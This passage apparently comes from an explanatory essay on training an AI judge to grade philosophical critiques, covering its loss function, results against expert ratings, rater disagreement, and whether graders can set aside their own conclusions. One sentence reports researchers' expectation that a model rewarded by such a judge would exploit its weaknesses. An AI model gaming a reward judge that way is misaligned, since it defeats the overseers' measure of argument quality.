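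$$-\sum_{d=0}^{9} q_d \log p_d$$

If the researchers had trained only on the average, the model could have produced a 6 by splitting its probability between 3 and 9.

The trained judge beat the original model on held-out critiques in all five splits of the data into training and test sets, and it closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8. On one split, the ranking loss fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data. A longer run with twelve passes reduced it to 0.053, even though it trained on only 262 critiques instead of 343.

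Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. The next table covers critiques in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the weak critique | Number | Original model's average | Original model gave 0.9 or more | Trained judge gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good reasoning. But the researchers selected some of the model-written critiques because earlier judges disagreed about them or rated them highly, so the 29% could partly reflect a set of critiques that tend to mislead judges. The original model also greatly overrated the weak human critiques, so the style of model-written critiques can't be the whole explanation.

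The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't simply memorised phrases. After the twelve-pass run, it did almost as well on Mandarin translations (0.055) as on the English originals. A cue that survives rewording and translation, such as how specific a critique is, could still explain some of the gain.

The tests don't show whether the judge also learned the experts' opinions. Cooper rated almost every critique in the 2025 release. If a rater tends to give higher ratings to critiques she agrees with, a judge trained on her ratings will learn that preference, which will reduce its error on her other ratings. The researchers suggest using such a judge to reward a model for better arguments, but they expect the model to find ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

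### Can a rater set the conclusion aside?

An argument can be valid, meaning its conclusion follows from its premises, and still be bad because a premise is false. A rater who grades more than validity must therefore decide whether to believe the premises, and that decision isn't independent of the conclusion.

Suppose a valid argument has $n$ premises. If $p_i$ is the probability that a rater gives to premise $i$, and $q$ is the probability the rater gives to the conclusion, consistency requires

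$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i) \ge 1 - q$$

A rater who thinks the conclusion of a valid argument has a 10% chance of being true must have doubts about the premises that add up to at least 0.9, where the doubt about each premise is one minus its probability. If there are two premises, this rater's average probability for them can't be above 0.55, whereas a rater who accepts the conclusion can give both 0.95. LMCA tells raters to use their own probability when they are unsure whether a claim is correct, so these two raters should give the same argument different marks for correctness, even though both are grading fairly. The effect is smaller in longer arguments. With nine premises, the sceptic's average could be as high as 0.9.

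One reply is to require only that premises be reasonable to believe, as Govier's criteria do. A rater can find a premise reasonable without believing it, and so has to judge which premises are reasonable but not which are true.

Another approach is to grade the argument from an agreed starting point. A companion to *MoReBench* has 150 dilemmas with rubrics for reasoning within a named moral theory, such as Kant's ethics or utilitarianism, so the grader doesn't have to decide whether the theory is right. For LMCA's strength rating, raters judge how much a critique should move someone who initially found the position convincing. Raters who disagree about the position can all imagine that person, but they may still disagree about how persuasive that person would find the critique, because that depends on how plausible the critique's own claims are.

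#### How much experts disagree

Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques and two others rate some of them. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. On the loss that averages errors over the dimensions, the raters' initial ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, their final ratings by 0.06 to 0.07, and GPT-5's ratings by 0.17.

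Large disagreements most often arose because raters read the text differently or had different standards for how much detail a refutation needs. The researchers found that disputes over the conclusion mattered much less. They mention one critique whose strength raters largely agreed on, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. That is encouraging, but it is only one case.

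Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique argues that a person born without legs and a person whose government removed their legs at birth are equally unable to walk, so it is odd to call only the second unfree. Three raters gave the critique between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, while Cooper gave it 0.35. For correctness, the three gave it 0.90 to 0.95 and Cooper gave it 0.34.

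When a critique depends on an intuition, a rater who doesn't share it has little reason to accept the critique's main claim. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that people's intuitions are often closely tied to their conclusions. They also point out that some positions depend entirely on a disputed claim, such as the claim that God exists. If a critique simply denies that claim, a rater has to take a side to grade it.

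The six raters may also share more assumptions than philosophers in general. A larger study could ask raters for their own views after they finish rating, then apply the two-sided test proposed for the non-exhaustive instruction, with opposed raters in place of opposed references. Suppose rater $A$ accepts the conclusion of critique $c$ and rejects that of critique $d$, while rater $B$ does the opposite. If, with invented ratings, $A$ gives $c$ 0.7 and $d$ 0.4, and $B$ gives $c$ 0.5 and $d$ 0.6, each critique is rated 0.2 higher by the rater who accepts its conclusion. Researchers could test judge models the same way, using pairs of models that give opposite answers to the question.

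#### Premises that nobody has defended before

For ordinary essays, a designer could tell the judge to accept any premise that a substantial share of philosophers accept. *MoReBench* similarly asks reviewers to remove criteria that assume claims a substantial share of moral philosophers reject. On the promise question, such a rule would protect essays on either side from being marked down for starting from familiar premises.

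It would give less protection to an essay with a new premise. Few philosophers may have considered the dissenting essay's premise about release, so the judge couldn't rely on their support and would have to assess the essay's own defence of that premise, including any counterexamples the essay answers. The judge's opinions could then affect the grade again.
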